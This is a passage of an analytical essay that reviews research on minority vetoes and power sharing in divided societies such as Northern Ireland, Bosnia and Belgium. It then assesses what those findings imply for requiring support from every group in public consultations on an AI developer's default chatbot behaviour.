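A group floor turns each group into a veto player. With a floor just above 50%, the group acts like its median member. With a floor of 70%, a move towards more warnings needs support from 70% of the group, so the decisive member wants fewer warnings than most of the group. Raising the floor therefore has the same effect as moving every group closer to the default.

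The theory does not imply that less change is bad. Cammett and Malesky (2012), in *Power Sharing in Postconflict Societies*, count stable policy among the possible benefits of having to build large coalitions. Whether stability is a benefit depends on how good the existing policy is.

### Evidence from many countries

Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, studied which institutions help democracies survive. They covered all democracies from 1975 to 2015, a period in which 37 broke down, and combined 19 indicators into three indices:

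- Inclusive power sharing gives several groups a part in the same decisions, for example through reserved posts or minority vetoes.
- Dispersive power sharing divides authority, usually by territory, as in a federation.
- Constraining power sharing limits what anyone in office can do, through independent courts, civilian control of the army and protection of religious freedom.

An average democracy had a 95.1% chance of surviving the next five years. If its level of constraining power sharing was one standard deviation higher, the chance was 97.5%, which roughly halves the risk of breakdown. Inclusive and dispersive power sharing had no significant effect across all democracies.

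The results were different in countries that had ended a civil war within the past ten years. Graham and colleagues estimated that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the index of constraining power sharing raised democracy's chance of survival in these countries by 20.9%. The same change raised it by 8.3% for inclusive power sharing and lowered it by 19.7% for dispersive power sharing. These estimates come from only 31 separate periods of democracy. In one of their checks, inclusive power sharing was associated with lower survival in countries with no current or recent civil war.

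The 8.3% is based on an index that combines mutual vetoes with other indicators, so it does not estimate the effect of vetoes alone. Strøm, Gates and colleagues describe the index in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*. Reserved executive posts have the strongest link to it, with a loading of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Mutual vetoes have a loading of 0.48, and about 65% of their variation is unrelated to what the indicators have in common. A country can therefore score high without any veto. The veto indicator also records only whether a veto exists, so it does not distinguish a veto over everything from a veto over language policy.

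The indices mostly record rules on paper. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, points out that Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 appears among the best examples of inclusive power sharing. Its 1960 constitution was formally in force, but Turkish Cypriots had no part in the government. The researchers also recorded whether governments followed the rules for some institutions, but not for vetoes, because violations are too difficult to observe reliably.

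In *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016) found that only constraining power sharing makes civil war less likely to start or return. They argue that it protects ordinary citizens, whereas the other forms focus on political elites. In related work, Strøm and colleagues, all of whom also worked on that study, report that inclusive power sharing promotes peace too, but only after a conflict.

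Cammett and Malesky studied how long peace lasted in countries that had agreed to share power after a civil conflict. Unusually, they measured mutual vetoes separately from shared executives, quotas and electoral systems. They expected vetoes to encourage stalemate and brinkmanship. Closed-list proportional representation, in which people vote for a party's whole list of candidates, stood out for lasting peace. That system gives small parties seats without giving any group a right to block a decision.

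Studies also disagree about what counts as power sharing. Sambanis compares three studies of civil wars since 1945, which count from 9 to 53 cases. He attributes many of the conflicting results to such differences in coding.

### The problem of selection

Governments tend to adopt vetoes and other forms of power sharing where violence has already happened or seems likely, so a simple comparison can make power sharing look like a cause of the conflict that led to it.

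In *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, Wucherpfennig models power sharing as a game in which a government decides whether to share power with a group, and the group then decides whether to fight. Suppose control of the government is worth 1 and the group loses 0.2 by fighting, whether or not it wins. If the government excludes the group, it will fight when its chance of winning is above 20%. If the government offers a share worth 0.4, and the group values it at half that because the promise may not last, the group will fight only when its chance is above 40%. The offer therefore prevents war only with groups whose chance is between 20% and 40%, because weaker groups would not have fought anyway and stronger ones still fight.

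Wucherpfennig studies 853 ethnic groups and 221 outbreaks of conflict from 1946 to 2017, and he finds that sharing power reduces conflict. A simple comparison would underestimate this effect if governments share power mainly with threatening groups, and overestimate it if they exclude the most dangerous groups to avoid fighting inside the government. His statistical model allows for both possibilities. He measures whether a group's representatives actually take part in the executive, with or without a formal veto.

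Simpler counts are consistent with this. According to The American Prospect (2012), excluded groups fought 90 armed conflicts after 1945, while groups that shared power fought 20. Excluded groups therefore fought 82% of these conflicts but make up only about 64% of the yearly observations in Wucherpfennig's data. The two sources count differently, so the comparison is rough, but the larger number of excluded groups probably explains only part of the gap between 90 and 20.

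Formal rules have a weaker record of preventing conflict than actual inclusion does. The American Prospect's article finds that political institutions have little direct effect on armed conflict. In *Power-sharing*, Bormann, Cederman and colleagues conclude that formal institutions matter mostly through the power-sharing they produce in practice. In *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) find that the outcome of a war largely determines whether a country adopts power-sharing arrangements, and that these arrangements do not stop conflict from returning.

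| Study | Subject | Are vetoes separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Survival of democracies | No, they are part of the inclusive index |
| Gates and colleagues | Start and return of civil war | No |
| Cammett and Malesky | Duration of peace after civil conflict | Yes |
| Wucherpfennig | Conflict involving ethnic groups | No, he measures a place in the executive |
| Pospieszna and Schneider | Return of civil war | No |
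| McCulloch | Use of vetoes | Yes, but mainly in Northern Ireland |

There is fairly good evidence that including groups in government reduces conflict, but it is weak evidence about vetoes, because a group can have ministers without a veto, and vice versa.

### Design features that may reduce deadlock

McCulloch and Vandeginste (2019), in *Veto power and power-sharing*, describe a shift in the research. Lijphart expected leaders to restrain themselves, whereas more recent scholars want rules that limit who can use a veto, on which issues, when and by what procedure. The evidence for such limits comes almost entirely from single countries.

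Many scholars favour a narrow scope for vetoes. Their case is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Judging by McCulloch's figures for Northern Ireland, a list of vital interests would have excluded about ten of the 33 topics. But no list covers everything that can matter to a group. She gives the example of the A5 road scheme, which was formally an infrastructure question but became a communal issue because it would have improved the link between Derry-Londonderry and Dublin. Cyprus had a short list and still reached deadlock, because Turkish Cypriot representatives used their veto on taxes to press other demands.

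The evidence for a high trigger is somewhat stronger, because Northern Ireland allows a comparison over time within one institution. From 1999 to 2002, when no party had the 30 members needed for a petition, the DUP co-signed one petition. Between 2011 and 2016, when it could act alone, it tabled most of the Assembly's petitions. The first period was shorter and the party's position in the Assembly had changed, so the trigger probably explains only part of the increase. The Assembly also had no petitions from January 2020 to January 2022, after the DUP fell below 30 seats, but by then the parties had promised restraint.

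Belgium's alarm bell is the main example of a veto that delays a decision instead of blocking it, and the country's language groups have used it only twice. A comparison published by Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, argues that this kind of "soft veto" discourages abuse and encourages mediation. It also notes that Belgium's communities already control their own education, language and culture policies, which leaves them with less to veto. Two uses in one country are too little evidence to tell whether the delay or the autonomy explains why the groups have used the alarm bell so rarely.

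Bosnia offers some evidence for an outside arbiter. Its Constitutional Court ruled on nine claims of vital interest between 1996 and 2013, and McCulloch reports that it upheld four. The court's willingness to reject claims may have discouraged weak ones. But Serb politicians could use entity voting instead, so the small number of claims is weak evidence that it did.

*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* proposes that a group should have to justify its veto with reasons that the whole society could accept, for example under human rights law. Courts could judge the reasons, although the article suggests that equality and human rights commissions may do it better. It illustrates a drawback of this requirement with a bill that lets local councils allocate social housing. A community that has suffered discrimination by councils wants to block the bill, but the right to adequate housing does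 not specify which level of government should decide, so the veto fails. The community's fears may later come true. *Vetoes, Deadlock and Deliberative Umpiring* adds that such arbiters are fairly common, but there is little research on how they should decide.

Constitutions also differ in whether they name the groups that hold a veto. Bosnia's does. In Macedonia, some laws need a majority among the representatives who say they belong to any community other than the largest. This rule can adapt as the population changes, but it counts all minorities together, so the smaller ones cannot block a law without the Albanians. Northern Ireland combines the two approaches. Its rules for signing a petition do not name any community, but the vote that follows depends on unionist and nationalist support. McCulloch argues that not naming communities at the petition stage encourages cooperation, and at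 least four petitions had signatures from both unionist and nationalist parties.

Naming the groups that hold a veto can make it hard to reform. In a later article, McCulloch notes that all Bosnian parties want to change the veto rules but cannot agree how. Serb parties in particular reject anything that might weaken their protection. Recent work has focused on how groups should justify vetoes. There appears to be no cross-country test of whether open rules cause less deadlock than rules for named groups.

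### Applying the findings to public input on AI

The findings on peace and democratic survival do not apply to AI consultations. When power sharing reduces conflict, it does so by giving groups that could take up arms a reason not to. People who vote on statements about a chatbot are not choosing between a settlement and a war, so the benefit of inclusive power sharing after civil wars is not evidence for requiring a minimum of support from every group. Constraining institutions, such as courts and civilian control of the army, support democracy by preventing coups and abuses of office, so their success does not show that fixed rights would work better for AI than such a minimum.

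Lijphart's reasons for expecting groups to use their vetoes sparingly do not apply either. Participants in a typical consultation never meet the other groups, so they have no retaliation to fear, and nobody holds them responsible for a deadlock. They may not know which group they are counted in, or that it has a veto, so the veto may not make them feel secure.

Horowitz's objection is also weaker here, because no party leader gains votes by calling a statement vital. It would be strong again if organisations campaigned among participants or if groups sent representatives to a council.

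A group floor also doesn't let groups use the threat of a veto to reach a compromise, because survey participants cannot bargain. McCulloch cites research by Cvete Koneska, who argues that threatening a veto is more likely to produce accommodation than using one, which can be destabilising.

A floor can also block a proposal without any organised objection, for example when many members of one group choose to pass. In Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Belgium, by contrast, most of the special procedures begin when politicians decide to object. A floor's effect depends on the spread of opinion, the level of the floor and how passes are counted, not on whether anyone holds back from objecting. The rare use of vetoes in parliaments is therefore no reason to expect a floor to block few proposals.

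Part of veto player theory applies to a requirement for support from every group. Its simplest version assumes that each actor compares a proposal with the existing policy and votes for whichever she prefers. That describes survey participants better than it describes politicians who trade votes or follow party leaders. Organisers can therefore expect fewer proposals to pass when they add groups whose views lie outside the range of views among the existing groups.

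The prediction of stable policy does not apply to a developer's default. In a parliament, an old law stays in place until the veto players agree to change it, but a developer can usually change its default without anyone's consent. Suppose that on the scale of medical warnings everyone in group A, with 700 people, prefers 30 and everyone in group B, with 300, prefers 70. If the developer moves its default from 35 to 65, most participants would vote to move it back, but a floor of 50% support in each group would block them because everyone in B prefers 65 to 35. Under this floor, the developer could choose any point between 30 and 70, and no proposal could replace it.

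A narrow scope is the easiest of the design features for organisers to copy. They could announce that statements about religion or language need support from every group, while all others need only overall support. Somebody would have to classify the statements, and the communal importance of some, like that of the A5 road, would not be obvious from their subject.

A higher trigger, meaning that more of a group's members must object to block a proposal, lowers the minimum support the proposal needs from that group. Suppose a group could block a proposal only if three quarters of its members voted against it, the same share that must sign to trigger Belgium's alarm bell procedure. B could still block the proposal that has 90% support in A and 25% in B, but no longer the one that has 85% and 40%. McCulloch sees a benefit in a high trigger because it makes parties find partners, but that benefit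 would disappear here because participants do not sign anything together.

Delay helps in Belgium because ministers from both language groups spend the 30 days looking for a solution. Nobody is negotiating after a survey closes, so a delay would be useful only if organisers used it to revise the statement and then asked the participants again.

An outside arbiter could work in a consultation because it does not depend on bargaining among voters. However, the arbiter would need reasons to assess, and a vote to disagree does not include any, so organisers would have to ask people why they object. The arbiter would also have to be independent of the developer.

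Selection is much less of a problem in AI consultations than in comparisons between countries, because organisers can apply an overall threshold and several group floors to the same recorded votes, then count which proposals each rule adopts and how often each group loses. Recounting the votes does not show whether people would vote differently if they knew their group had a veto. To test that, organisers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the floor and compare how the two halves vote.
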